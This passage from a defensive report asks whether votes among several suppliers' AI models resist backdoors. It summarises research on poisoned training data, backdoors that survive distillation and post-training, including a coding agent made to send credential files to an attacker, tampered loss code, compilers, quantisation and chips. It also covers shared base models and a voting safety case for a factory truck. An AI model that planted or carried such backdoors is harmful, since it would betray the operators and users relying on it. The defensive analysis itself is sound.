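In most of these experiments, every training example came from the poisoned source, which favoured the attacker. A supplier that mixed in other data would probably see a weaker effect. The preferences were also general opinions, which might sway a vote on which product to buy but would not make the models run a particular command. Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the models more likely to favour Catholicism. This trigger worked even though half of the data was clean.

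### Which backdoors survive distillation?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain much more information.

Ordinary backdoors mostly disappear during distillation. De Muri and colleagues used the Alpaca requests to distill teachers with six published backdoors, and the triggers worked less than 6% of the time in every student. Attackers usually choose rare triggers to avoid discovery, so the training requests seldom contain them and the student has little chance to learn what they do.

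An attacker who plans for distillation can pass a backdoor to the student much more reliably. When De Muri and colleagues built triggers from combinations of common words, the backdoor worked up to 60% of the time in students from the same model family. They also tested one pair from different suppliers, with Llama 2 as the teacher and Mistral as the student. A backdoor that made the model answer in French worked 69% of the time in the student. A second backdoor, which removed the teacher's safety limits, did not really transfer, because the student gave harmful answers about 21% of the time with or without the trigger.

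Two later papers tested how the result depends on the distillation method. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) used a backdoor that made the teacher refuse requests, and *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used one that made the teacher give harmful answers. In both papers, the teacher and student were from the same model family.

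| Experiment | Trigger in the training requests | What the student learned from | Backdoor success in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Not added | Teacher's text | 0–3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Not added | Teacher's probabilities | 19–86% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2% of requests | Teacher's text | 57% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2% of requests | Teacher's probabilities for its own text | 53–62% |
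| Fu and colleagues | 2% of requests | Teacher's probabilities for the student's text | 89% |

The results for text appear to conflict because only some of the experiments included the trigger in the training requests. When it is included, the teacher writes the payload and the student can copy it. Otherwise, the teacher's text contains almost no sign of the backdoor. The student can still learn the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities, because common words that form part of the trigger make the payload slightly more likely even when the full trigger is absent.

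Suppliers usually cannot get full probabilities from a competitor's commercial service, so they would have to train on its text. This makes a triggered backdoor less likely to pass between them, unless an attacker also gets the trigger into the requests. Open-weight models are riskier because anyone can run them and read their probabilities. A supplier that copies the weights directly also copies the backdoor, with no distillation step that might remove it.

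The same condition applies to images. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), four standard backdoors worked over 96% of the time in the teachers but less than 1% of the time in students trained on clean photographs. A backdoor based on patterns already common in photographs worked at least 94% of the time in the same test. It stopped working completely when the student's training data contained no images of the category the attacker wanted the student to output.

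A signature backdoor should not survive distillation, because ordinary training requests do not contain valid signatures. The student therefore trains on the same outputs that a clean teacher would produce.

### What would keep the same poison out of several models?

Different filters can produce quite different datasets from the same crawl. When Alrashed and Orabona removed duplicates across seven Arabic datasets, 94% of the documents in ArabicWeb24 remained, compared with 56% in FineWeb-2.

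Two suppliers' models can learn the same backdoor even if their training datasets overlap little. Suppose an attacker tries to plant text on 190,000 pages, and each supplier's filter lets through a different 0.13% of them. The two datasets may have no poisoned page in common, yet each contains about 250 poisoned pages that teach the same backdoor. A second filter helps only if it removes most of the poison. Suppliers could, for example, have a model rewrite the training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed strange-looking poison, such as text that teaches a model to produce nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

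Some filters could make the problem worse. Alrashed and Orabona recommend keeping text that appears in at least two datasets, because several teams have separately judged it worth keeping. Models trained on such text did better in their tests. But if many suppliers followed this advice, their datasets would become more alike, and text that had passed several filters would be more likely to reach every supplier.

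Using crawls from different dates protects against text that was online only briefly, but does little against text that stays online for years and appears in successive crawls. A supplier whose data predates the attack is safe from it, but will need newer data for its model to cover recent events.

Private data helps when it replaces the shared crawl. Adding it to the crawl leaves the poisoned documents in place, and if the attack depends on their number rather than their share of the data, the addition doesn't weaken it. Using private data only in the later stages of training is not enough either, since the backdoor in the experiments by Hu and colleagues survived three stages of clean training. Buyers should also check whether "private" data is exclusive to one supplier, because a publisher may license the same archive to several.

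The strongest protection would be for suppliers to train on separate collections of text, and some largely separate collections exist. *Common Corpus* (2025) presents a large open dataset that shared less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names with the 1,000 biggest websites in FineWeb. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a separate crawl of German academic websites, in which only 5% of web pages and 9% of PDFs had a possible match in any of three other German datasets. An attacker could still poison two collections, but would have to get past two different selection processes. However, a model trained on a smaller or more specialised collection may be less capable.

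The voting rule determines how many suppliers need separate data. With a two-of-three vote, no more than one supplier can safely use Common Crawl. If all the models must agree, only one needs separate data, so a buyer could pair a model trained on Common Crawl with one trained on a separate collection.

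## Which base models and software tools do suppliers share?

Suppliers with separate data can still start from the same base model, or train and run their models with the same software. A compromise of that model or software could then affect several suppliers' products.

### How two products can contain the same weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and offer it under a new name. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by training on new examples. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory, and merging combines the weights of several models. An adapter adds a small trainable module and leaves the original weights unchanged, so two products that use different adapters on the same base model contain identical copies of it, including any backdoor.

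A well-known recent case of an undisclosed base model is Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor announced on 19 March 2026. The launch post did not name a base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). VentureBeat reports that within hours, a developer called Fynn intercepted the traffic between Cursor's program and its servers and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". This pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it again.

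Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code, then updated all its weights using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well.

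Cursor had a commercial licence, and none of these reports alleges that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. But a buyer who chose Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 as two independent voters would have unknowingly relied on a single base model. Cursor has since been more open, stating on its *Composer* page that Composer 2.5 starts from the same version of Kimi K2.5 and that 85% of the computing power went into Cursor's additional training.

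Other suppliers have been slow to name their base models. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) describes two examples. The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026, and developers soon found "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file. In September, the Saudi company HUMAIN presented HUMAIN M3 as "100% Saudi". Readers noticed that it was exactly the same size as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and the person who had announced HUMAIN M3 then confirmed that MiniMax M3 was the base.

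A supplier's country is therefore a poor guide to a model's origin. Composer 2, Rakuten AI 3.0 and HUMAIN M3 are built on Chinese base models from three different companies, so a vote among them would not depend on a single base. HUMAIN M3 and MiniMax M3 share a base, so a vote between those two would depend on it.

### How concentrated are open models?

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 2,556,240 models collected there in February 2026. About 750,000 had a recorded parent model. After cleaning the data, the researchers built a network of 685,139 models, of which only 61,386 were base models. The largest connected group contained 43.7% of the network.

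That figure overstates how many models share an ancestor. The group includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which are separate base models. A merged model can connect two families even though neither inherits anything from the other. The figure also gives an unused model the same weight as a popular one.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads before late 2022, but their share later fell sharply. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek's had 9.6% of downloads, Qwen's had 4.6%, and those from an online community that publishes converted copies of other developers' models had 16.4%. Downloads seem to be counted under whoever uploaded the copy, so the proportion containing DeepSeek or Qwen weights was probably higher.

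A recorded parent model is useful evidence of a shared base, but a missing one is little evidence against it, because the records depend on what uploaders disclose. Longpre and colleagues hired people to research 2,875 of the most downloaded models because the site's records often lacked details such as the models' origins. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) that only 67% of 1.86 million models had a descriptive page, and that child models tended to have shorter pages than their parents. Products available only through their supplier's own service, such as Composer 2.5, do not appear in these records.

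### Can a shared backdoor survive each supplier's training?

A shared base would matter less if each supplier's own training removed the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with three open coding models. They taught each model to respond to a certain comment in the code it was reading by sending an attacker a file of the kind that often holds passwords. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first on 5,000 clean examples of coding work and then by reinforcement learning.

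The clean examples cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. Reinforcement learning barely changed that rate. The researchers also tried preparing the backdoored models to withstand later training, without using the developer's data. With this preparation, the attack on the 7-billion-parameter model worked 76% of the time after both stages, instead of 20%.

The preparation makes the backdoor stronger before release and reduces the conflict between it and clean training. Let $L_b$ be the model's error on the backdoor task, and let $g_b$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of its errors on the backdoor and clean tasks. A small step of clean training, of size $\eta$, changes the weights $\theta$ so that

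$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the dot product of the two gradients, $g_b\cdot g_c$, is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. The preparation makes the gradients more compatible, so clean training removes less of the backdoor. It still removed some, and after the clean examples, the prepared backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model worked 74% of the time. This preparation is a particular problem for voting because the suppliers all train their models for the same job. An attacker who knows the job could prepare one base model so that its backdoor survives training by several suppliers.

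The table shows how this could affect a system that acts only when two products built from the same backdoored base agree. Zhan and colleagues did not test such a pair, so the last two columns give results for two cases, one where the products respond independently and one where they respond to exactly the same triggered inputs.

| Base model | Success against one product | Against both, if independent | Against both, if identical |
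|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, ordinary backdoor | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 7 billion parameters, prepared backdoor | 76% | 58% | 76% |
| 30 billion parameters, ordinary backdoor | 8% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 30 billion parameters, prepared backdoor | 36% | 13% | 36% |

Each success rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. A developer would probably have noticed something wrong with the 30-billion-parameter model that had the ordinary backdoor, because it solved only 6.7% of a standard set of coding tasks, down from 33.7% for the original.

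Other experiments also found that whether a backdoor survives depends on the attack. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) report that ordinary backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean training, while one with a specially chosen trigger kept more than 99%. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor activated by input length still worked about 40% of the time after the model was trained on an unrelated task.

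None of these experiments involved as much further training as Composer 2 received. More training might remove more of a backdoor, but the share of computing power that a supplier uses for further training does not show how much of the backdoor remains. A buyer should assume that two products built on the same base model may share any backdoor in it, even if both suppliers have changed the model a great deal.

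### Training libraries and loss code

Suppliers that use different base models may still rely on the same software. In *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), Cursor thanks the teams behind three free tools, PyTorch, Ray and ThunderKittens, and the hosting company Fireworks. A tampered tool can put the same backdoor into several suppliers' models if the attack works on all of them unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker has to prepare a separate attack for each model.

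Attackers have already compromised packages that AI developers use. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test releases on Linux could receive this package, which copied files from their computers. In March 2026, attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, a library that sends requests to many suppliers' models. The tampered versions were designed to steal passwords and access keys.

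Neither attack is known to have planted a backdoor in a model. But malicious code that runs during training could change the weights as well as copy files, and an attacker could use stolen passwords to get into a supplier's training system. A compromised random-number library could plant the same cryptographic backdoor in several models of a suitable type.

The loss code is another possible target. It calculates how wrong the model's answers are, and training then changes the weights to reduce that error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only this code, without seeing the training data or the finished model. The tampered code copies training examples as they arrive, adds the trigger and gives the copies false labels. It then replaces the normal loss with

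$$\ell=\alpha_0\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean examples, and the second rewards the payload on triggered examples. Choosing $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ is difficult because the wrong balance would leave the model unable to learn one of the tasks. The attacker can't adjust them after releasing the code, so the code calculates a suitable balance during training.

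Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used this method to plant triggers as small as a single pixel in image classifiers. They also backdoored a face-counting model so that it secretly identified particular people. Since the code adapts to each model, two suppliers with different data and base models could install the same update and train the same backdoor into their models. The attacker needs to know the general task, so code written for image classifiers would not plant the same backdoor in a language model.

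A developer could find such an attack by reading the code. But when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined three popular repositories, the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss (how its numbers are arranged), not whether its values were right. These repositories may have better tests now.

### Compilers and quantisation

After training, a machine-learning compiler turns the model into instructions for a particular type of chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a tampered compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. The backdoor does not depend on the model's weights, so checking the training data or the trained model would not reveal it.

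A compiler could put the same backdoor into unrelated models that take the same kind of input. In principle, it could add the signature checker from the 2022 black-box construction, which is ordinary program code. Diverse double-compiling could help show whether the compiler matches its source code.

Quantisation creates a different problem, because it changes the weights after the developer may have finished testing. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) made language models that behaved normally at full precision but produced harmful results, such as insecure code, once quantised. The attacker is the publisher of the model, and the attack works without tampering with the quantisation software. Two suppliers that download the same model and quantise it in the same way could both activate the hidden behaviour. They could also get the same tampered copy from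 someone who publishes quantised versions of popular models.

It would be harder to use a tampered quantisation tool to plant the same backdoor in unrelated models, because the tool would have to find suitable changes to each model's weights. The tool could easily make all the models less accurate, but ordinary testing would probably expose that.

### Serving software, hosting and chips

Serving software loads a model, passes it requests and returns its answers. An attacker who tampers with this software can make it check each request for a trigger and, if it finds one, return the payload without running the model. The same code would work at every supplier that uses the software, however different their models are.

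The buyer's own software needs the same protection. If a system contacts three suppliers through one library, such as LiteLLM, all three answers pass through that library before they reach the voter. An attacker who compromised the library could replace every answer with the payload, and the voter would report unanimous agreement. Using a separate connection and different software for each supplier would make this harder.

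A hosting company has similar power because it controls the computers that models run on. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor used Fireworks' platform to train Composer 2 by reinforcement learning and to run it. There is no suggestion that Fireworks did anything wrong. But if two suppliers use the same host, a dishonest employee or an intruder there might be able to change both models' weights or answers. An outage, by contrast, would stop both models and could make the system abstain.

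Changing a chip is harder, and the attack may not spread as easily. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a hardware Trojan to the design of a commercial AI chip. When the chip ran a particular traffic-sign classifier, the Trojan replaced 30 of the model's parameters during processing, which gave the model a backdoor. The stored model and its software remained clean.

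The replacement parameters worked only for that classifier. An attacker who wanted to control three different models through the same type of chip would have to prepare replacements for each and update them when the suppliers changed their models. A simpler Trojan could crash the chips or corrupt their calculations and so disrupt all three models, but it probably wouldn't make them agree on the attacker's answer. Products with the same base model could be more vulnerable if their suppliers had left most of the weights unchanged.

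### How can a buyer detect a common ancestor?

Models built from the same base usually keep its tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. A buyer who cannot see the tokenizers can easily compare them by sending the same unusual text to two services and checking how many tokens each charges for. A match is only a reason to look further, because separately trained models can use the same public tokenizer. A supplier can also replace the tokenizer, so a difference does not rule out a common base. Configuration files and model sizes revealed the bases of Rakuten AI 3.0 and HUMAIN M3, but a supplier can alter or hide these too.

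Comparing weights is much more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely the similarities between two models would be if each had started from its own random weights. The team tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. A supplier could defeat the basic test by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers. The paper also presents a version that resists this by comparing the models' internal activity.

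These tests require access to both models' weights, which commercial suppliers rarely give. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' outputs. It gives a suspected parent and child the same prompts and counts how often they produce the same next token. If they agree much more often than unrelated models do, the test reports a connection. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the connections it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones.

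If a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a product was built on a particular base model, a negative result from a test that detects 85% of such cases would lower that chance to about 4%. This assumes the test works as well on the product as it did in the study, where the largest models had 4 billion parameters. Composer 2's base model has about a trillion, and heavy further training might make the base model harder to detect.

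The buyer should also test each product against well-known open models as well as against the other products, because two models derived from the same base may each resemble that base more than they resemble each other. This won't work if the base is a private model that the buyer cannot query. Wei and colleagues mention other ways to trace undocumented links between models, including one that compares how models' gradients respond to small changes, but that method would need more access than an ordinary customer has.

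A supplier can give more precise information than any of these tests, such as the exact version of the base model, who quantised it and which company hosts it. Buyers should ask for these details in writing and check them where they can, because a supplier may not mention the base model, as in the Composer 2 launch post.

Even a perfect ancestry test would miss backdoors that reach models by other routes, such as shared text, distillation or tampered loss code.

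## What must a safety case show before relying on different suppliers?

No single test can show that a backdoor hasn't reached several suppliers' models, so a buyer has to combine different kinds of evidence. Engineers do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that people can check separately.

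Suppose a driverless truck carries parts across a factory yard. At each crossing, a camera takes a picture, and models from suppliers A, B and C each classify the crossing as "clear" or "blocked". The truck drives on if at least two models output "clear" and otherwise stops. An attacker might plant a backdoor in supplier A's model that makes it output "clear" whenever a certain sticker is in view, even if the sticker is on the jacket of a worker in the crossing.

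The buyer wants to claim that a backdoor in one supplier's model cannot make the truck hit someone. This depends on six smaller claims:

1. At least two models lack the backdoor and will detect the person.
2. No shared route could put the same backdoor into two models.
3. The harm would be visible in the outputs that the voter compares.
4. No model can act or leak data before the vote.
5. The voter works correctly, and nobody can tamper with it.
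6. Stopping is safe.

### How nuclear regulators credit diversity

Nuclear regulators have judged similar arguments for decades. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to look for faults that could disable several safety systems at once. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, now applies the criteria in its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) to digital control systems.

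A plant's owner can rule out a common-cause failure by showing that the parts of a system are sufficiently different. Each part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share resources, such as power supplies or memory, whose failure could defeat that function. They must also not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them. The owner has to keep checking that each part works.

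The owner can rely on testing instead, but only for very simple designs, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A camera-based detector could never meet this requirement, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible versions.

Another option is a backup that is unlikely to suffer the same failure. It may do the same job or a different one, and it may be manual if the operator has enough time to use it. US design rules also require reactors to have two independent systems, based on different principles, for controlling the nuclear reaction.

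The NRC criteria cover accidental design defects, not sabotage. An attacker will look for the weakest tool that the suppliers share, so a buyer worried about backdoors should treat the criteria as a minimum. Regulators elsewhere agree that diversity is needed but accept different ways of showing that a plant can handle common-cause failures, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

### Do enough models lack the backdoor?

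Testing the finished models cannot show that their suppliers are independent, so the safety case needs evidence about how each supplier made its model. The buyer needs to know who could change the weights, who chose the random numbers used in training, and whether an outsider has audited the supplier's security. The claim of independence fails if one attacker breaks into two suppliers, or if one supplier resells another's model under a new name. Each update is a new model, so the buyer needs new evidence for it.

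The clean models must also detect the person. Suppose each misses one person in 1,000. If supplier A's model has a backdoor, the truck will drive on whenever B's or C's model misses the person. If their mistakes are independent, this happens in about two of every 1,000 crossings where the backdoor is triggered.

To look for shared routes, the buyer can list what each supplier uses. This table shows what the buyer of the truck might find.

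| Possible shared route | Supplier A | Supplier B | Supplier C | Models one compromise could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Own recordings | Public dataset D | Public dataset D | 2 |
| Labelling of images | Contractor L | Own staff | Contractor L | 2 |
| Base model | Open model M | None | Will not say | 2 |
| Random numbers for training | Chosen by buyer | Library's generator | Library's generator | 2 |
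| Training library | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch | 3 |
| Chip in the truck | Type X | Type X | Type Y | 2 |
| Camera and its software | Buyer's | Buyer's | Buyer's | 3 |

The buyer should count "will not say" as shared until the supplier provides evidence that it is not. An ancestry test might provide part of that evidence. Under the two-of-three rule, a shared entry in any row of this table could defeat the claim. For some rows, though, the buyer may be able to show that one attack would not work on both models. For example, a hardware Trojan that replaces particular weights in A's model would not plant the same backdoor in B's.

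The buyer could also change the rule so that the truck stops if any model reports "blocked". An attacker would then need to control all three models to prevent a stop, so only the training library and the camera would remain a concern. Gashi and colleagues describe the same trade-off in safety systems where any one channel can shut down a plant. An attacker who controls one channel can cause needless shutdowns, but must control every channel to prevent a necessary one.

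The safety case needs separate evidence for the camera, because if someone tampers with it so that it removes people from the picture, three uncompromised models will all report "clear". The models also share a training library, PyTorch. Under the NRC's criterion on shared tools, they would get no credit for diversity unless the buyer could show that a fault in PyTorch could not affect all of them.

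The buyer can rarely remove every shared route, so it has to decide which to remove first. In *Achieving effective diversity between redundant software-based components*, Strigini (2007) recommends starting from the threats. Engineers list what could go wrong, pick out the threats that other defences do not reduce enough, and choose differences that address those. Using different chips, for example, would not protect against poisoned data in dataset D.

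Strigini also reports a mathematical result about two versions made by equivalent processes. Replacing an influence they share with two separate influences of the same kind and quality never makes the pair less reliable on average. Moving supplier C to a separate but equally good dataset should therefore help, even if C still shares other things with B. The result applies to systems that fail only when both versions fail, so it does not automatically apply to a two-of-three vote.

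### Would the vote catch the harm?

In the truck, the voter can detect a harmful "clear" because the other models report "blocked". But if A's model also estimates a safe speed, and the truck uses that estimate unchecked, a backdoor could cause a crash while the model votes correctly. The buyer should trace every output that affects the truck and check that those affecting safety go through the voter.

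The way the voter combines outputs also matters. If three models output distances of 10, 10.5 and 100 metres, the average is about 40 metres, but the median is 10.5. One backdoored model can shift the average by any amount, but it cannot push the median outside the range of the outputs from the two models without backdoors.

The safety case must also show that no model can bypass the voter. Each model should run on the buyer's hardware, in a separate compartment with no network connection, no access to the motors or the other models, and only a one-word output. If the models run on the suppliers' servers, the pictures leave the factory before any vote. NRC staff would accept a hardware device that passes data in only one direction as protection against electronic intrusion into nuclear safety systems. A similar device could let the truck send records out without letting commands in.

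The buyer can test the isolation by replacing a model with a hostile program that tries to reach the motors, read the other models' memory or open a network connection. Remote access for updates would break the isolation, as would a model file that can run other code when the truck loads it. Under the stricter voting rule, even a perfectly isolated model could leak a little information to someone watching the truck by choosing when to make it stop.

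### Can the buyer trust the voter and the stop?

Engineers can easily test the voter on every possible combination of inputs, which is impossible for the detectors. Each of the three detectors can output "clear", "blocked" or nothing, so the voter can receive only 27 combinations. If the voter keeps no memory of earlier votes, engineers can test all 27 and read the whole program. The voter should treat a missing or badly formed answer as "blocked" and check that all three answers refer to the same picture.

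The voter could still fail if it runs on the same computer as a hostile model, or if a technician can change the voting rule without anyone noticing. It could also freeze. The NRC gives the example of a watchdog timer, a separate device that puts equipment into a safe state if the main system stops responding. The truck could have one that applies the brakes when no valid vote arrives in time.

Evidence that stopping is safe would include braking tests with a full load and a review of every place where the truck might stop. The claim would fail if the truck could block a fire exit or stop on a railway crossing. A needless stop can also be harder to handle than a complete failure. The NRC warns that if a safety system starts only partly but indicates success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it had not started at all. In the yard, one truck might brake while the display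 shows that the whole fleet has stopped.

Someone must also decide when to restart. Before restarting, a remote operator should have to look at the crossing through a separate camera or send someone to check it, so that they don't override a real alarm out of habit.

### Planting a known backdoor

The buyer can test much of this by planting a harmless backdoor. A simple way is to have a small program between A's model and the voter change the model's answer to "clear" whenever the picture contains a chosen sticker. The test uses a dummy in place of the person.

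| Models with the planted backdoor | Sticker on the dummy | Expected result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Truck stops | Check ordinary detection |
| None | Yes | Truck stops | Check that the sticker does not confuse clean models |
| A | Yes | Truck stops | Test the claim |
| A and B | Yes | Truck drives on | Check that the planted backdoor works |

The buyer should repeat the third test with the backdoor in B and then in C, and include poor light and bad weather. Most runs can use recorded pictures, and the rest can use the real truck. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, the buyer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 for that trigger and those conditions. If each clean model misses one person in 1,000, the two-of-three rule would probably fail about six times in 3,000 runs, which would be a good reason to adopt the stricter rule.

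This test provides evidence about the voter, the stop and how well the clean models detect people. The tester chose which models would have the backdoor, so the test can't provide evidence about whether an attacker has already reached two suppliers.

### Why a number for independence is hard to defend

A manager or regulator may ask for the probability that two of the models share a backdoor. Multiplying the suppliers' separate risks will underestimate this probability if a backdoor can reach both suppliers by the same route or if one attacker targets both.

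Scoring how different the designs are is not enough. There is a scoring method for nuclear control systems, but the NRC warns that it "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the only basis for a decision. According to the NRC, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these common failures are, although engineers can still study their consequences.

Strigini explains that better data may not help much because joint failure depends on which inputs the mistakes affect. Experts have some idea which development methods lead to which mistakes, but they don't know which inputs those mistakes will affect. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, point out that even an expensive experiment would show how well a particular difference worked in one project, but not whether it would work in the next.

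The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that no method currently exists to quantify the failure rate of even a single AI component. The safety case should therefore rest on the evidence about shared routes and present any calculation as an illustration.

### Guidance on diversity for AI

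The same paper is one of the few official documents to apply these ideas directly to AI. The three regulators expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful, so that safety never depends entirely on one element. They suggest combining AI with the simplest possible technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm, and using conventional systems to limit what the AI can output. However, they say the paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and it gives no test for whether two suppliers' models are different enough.

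International standards bodies are working on the subject too. The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) covers redundancy, ensembles and diversity in about a page, next to a section on using a supervision function to keep a system within safe limits. The British standards body BSI says a planned series, TS 22440, will cover conventional safety functions that protect AI systems, and how security threats affect safety. Comments on a draft of its third part closed in April 2026.

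Regulators are also practising with AI safety cases. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that experts in a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency worked through a mock case for AI that monitors nuclear plants in real time. For now, a buyer who wants detailed criteria for diversity will probably have to adapt criteria written for ordinary digital systems.

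### What three suppliers cost

Three similar detectors need about three times the computing power of one, plus three licences and three sets of updates to check. The truck may also need a larger computer and battery.

The number of needless stops depends on the voting rule. Suppose each model wrongly reports "blocked" at 1% of clear crossings, and these mistakes are independent. One model alone would cause 10 needless stops per 1,000 clear crossings. The two-of-three rule would cut this to about 0.3. Stopping whenever any model reports "blocked" would give more protection but raise the number to about 30.

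Weaker models can also make the vote less accurate than the best model alone. Suppose A's model misses one person in 1,000, while B's and C's each miss one in 100. If B and C always miss the same people, they will outvote A, and the truck will miss one person in 100. Under the stricter rule, adding a model cannot make the truck miss more people, but an inaccurate one will still add false alarms.

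More suppliers also mean more chances of a leak, which matters more when flaws are common. Gashi and colleagues calculated that, if three of the seven encryption products on the market had serious flaws, using three different ones would be worthwhile only when a hijacked vote did more than eight times as much harm as a leak. A collision is probably more than eight times as harmful as a leaked picture of a factory yard.

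### Second model, simple check or one trusted supplier?

Instead of buying more detectors, the factory could fit the truck with a laser scanner that measures distances and applies the brakes when anything is too close. A sticker that triggers a backdoor in a camera model would not affect the scanner. The scanner also has no training data or base model to share with the detectors, and its simple rule is much easier to check.

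Littlewood and Strigini broadly agree with the common view that the most useful differences are those made early in a design, such as giving two channels different ways to detect the same danger. Early differences tend to produce others in the code and in how it runs. Writing the same design in a different programming language is much less useful.

A simple check also makes the argument about probability easier. The Centre for Software Reliability has studied systems in which one channel is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no faults at all. If the scanner's faults are unrelated to when the camera models fail, then

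$$P(\text{both fail})\le P(\text{camera models fail})\times P(\text{scanner has a fault})$$

An attacker who controls every camera model can make them all certain to miss a person. But if engineers are 99% sure that the scanner has no fault that could make it miss a person, the chance that the camera models and the scanner all fail is still at most 1%. The 99% is a judgement, but it concerns one simple device instead of the relationship between several complicated ones. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the scanner.

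The case for a second learned model is strongest where no simple check is enough. A scanner that covers only one horizontal plane may miss a load hanging from a crane, and it cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a child's coat. For some tasks, such as judging loan applications, a simple rule can only limit the damage, for example by sending every large loan to a member of staff. A model from another supplier can assess the whole application, but it may have the same backdoor as the first.

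The buyer could instead spend the money on assuring one supplier. It might pay for access to the training data, choose the random numbers used in training, and hire another company to repeat parts of the training. This could also make the model more accurate and uncover ordinary mistakes. Working with one developer has practical advantages too. Strigini notes that Boeing did not use software diversity in the 777's flight computers, mainly so that its developers could communicate freely.

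In the earlier illustration, where a tenth of each supplier's risk came from a shared route, a two-of-three vote reduced the risk about eightfold. Assurance that made one supplier ten times safer would reduce it slightly more. But the buyer would struggle to prove either reduction, and with only one supplier, no vote would keep anything the auditors missed from reaching the brakes. Assurance is therefore most attractive when only one supplier's model is good enough, or when the system's outputs are too hard to compare.

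The scanner is the best first purchase for the truck, because it protects against a backdoor in all three camera models and needs little computing power. A second supplier is worth adding for dangers the scanner cannot detect, if the table of shared routes shows a real difference from the first. For loan decisions, the second supplier should come sooner, because no simple check can replace the model's judgement. Staff should decide the cases on which the models disagree.
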